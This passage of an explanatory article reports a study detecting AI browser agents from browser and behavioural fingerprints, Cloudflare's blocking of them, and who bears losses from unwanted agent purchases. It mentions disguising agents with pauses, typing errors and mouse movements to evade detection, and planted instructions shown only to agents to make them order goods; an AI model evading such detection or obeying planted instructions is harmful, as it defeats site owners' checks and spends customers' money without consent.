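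The site collected browser fingerprints, which combine details such as screen size, installed fonts and time zone. It also collected behavioural fingerprints, which describe how visitors type, scroll and move the mouse. The researchers used 80% of the recordings to train a program to tell the agents from people and from one another, then tested it on the rest. They scored it with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and falls when the program misses members of a group or wrongly assigns others to it.

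| Evidence used | F1 on familiar tasks | Lowest F1 on an unfamiliar task |
|---|---|---|
| Browser fingerprint | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behavioural fingerprint | 0.999 | 0.63 |
| Both | 1.000 | 0.93 |

Browser fingerprints were weaker evidence than behaviour because they mostly reflect the computer. Atlas, Claude and Browser Use had identical fingerprints on the same Mac, but their behaviour differed much more. Browser Use left an average of about five thousandths of a second between keystrokes, far less than any person does. ChatGPT Agent sometimes identified its computer as a Mac but pasted text with the Windows keyboard shortcut. The lack of mouse movement between clicks was another strong clue that a visitor was an agent.

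The last column comes from a harder test, in which the program had to classify visits for a task it had not seen in training. Behaviour alone was much less reliable in this test, because both people and agents behave differently on a flight form than in a forum. The combined score remained high. On familiar tasks, it stopped improving after about a minute of activity, so a website could act on the result while many visits were still under way.

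The perfect score is less impressive for a shop that needs to avoid turning customers away, because only about 109 of the test recordings came from people. Even if these recordings were independent, the program could still misclassify up to 2.7% of human visits, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a shop with a million human visits a day would wrongly flag 27,000 of them. The risk may be greater for people unlike the students, such as those who use a keyboard or screen reader and never move a mouse. Some of them could be the people who benefit most from an agent.

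Wang and colleagues also tested the free bot-blocking tools of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites. Only Manus was unable to complete the tasks. Manus is listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it had identified itself. The other six agents completed the tasks, although Cloudflare blocked some of ChatGPT Agent's requests.

Developers could make their agents harder to detect by adding pauses, typing errors and mouse movements. The study did not test agents with these disguises, and its program can identify only the seven agents it was trained on. Better detection also creates a risk for users, because a criminal could use the same clues to show a planted instruction only to agents. People who checked the page themselves would see nothing wrong.

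### Who pays for an unwanted purchase

The August decision concerns the two anti-hacking laws, so it does not settle who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing. If a planted instruction made an agent order running shoes, the order would come from the customer's own account, so the customer would have to persuade the shop or the bank that it was unauthorised.

The reasoning that helped Perplexity could make this harder. If the customer counts as the visitor when an agent goes to a shop, the shop may argue that the customer also placed the order. That argument is not conclusive. Someone can send an agent into a store without agreeing to everything it buys, and payment law need not define authorisation the way hacking law does.

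An agent's mistake could be even harder to resolve than a theft, because there is no thief to pursue. If an employee asks for "the usual toner" and the agent orders 40 boxes, the employer would have to return the goods or argue that the developer should pay because the agent misinterpreted a vague request.
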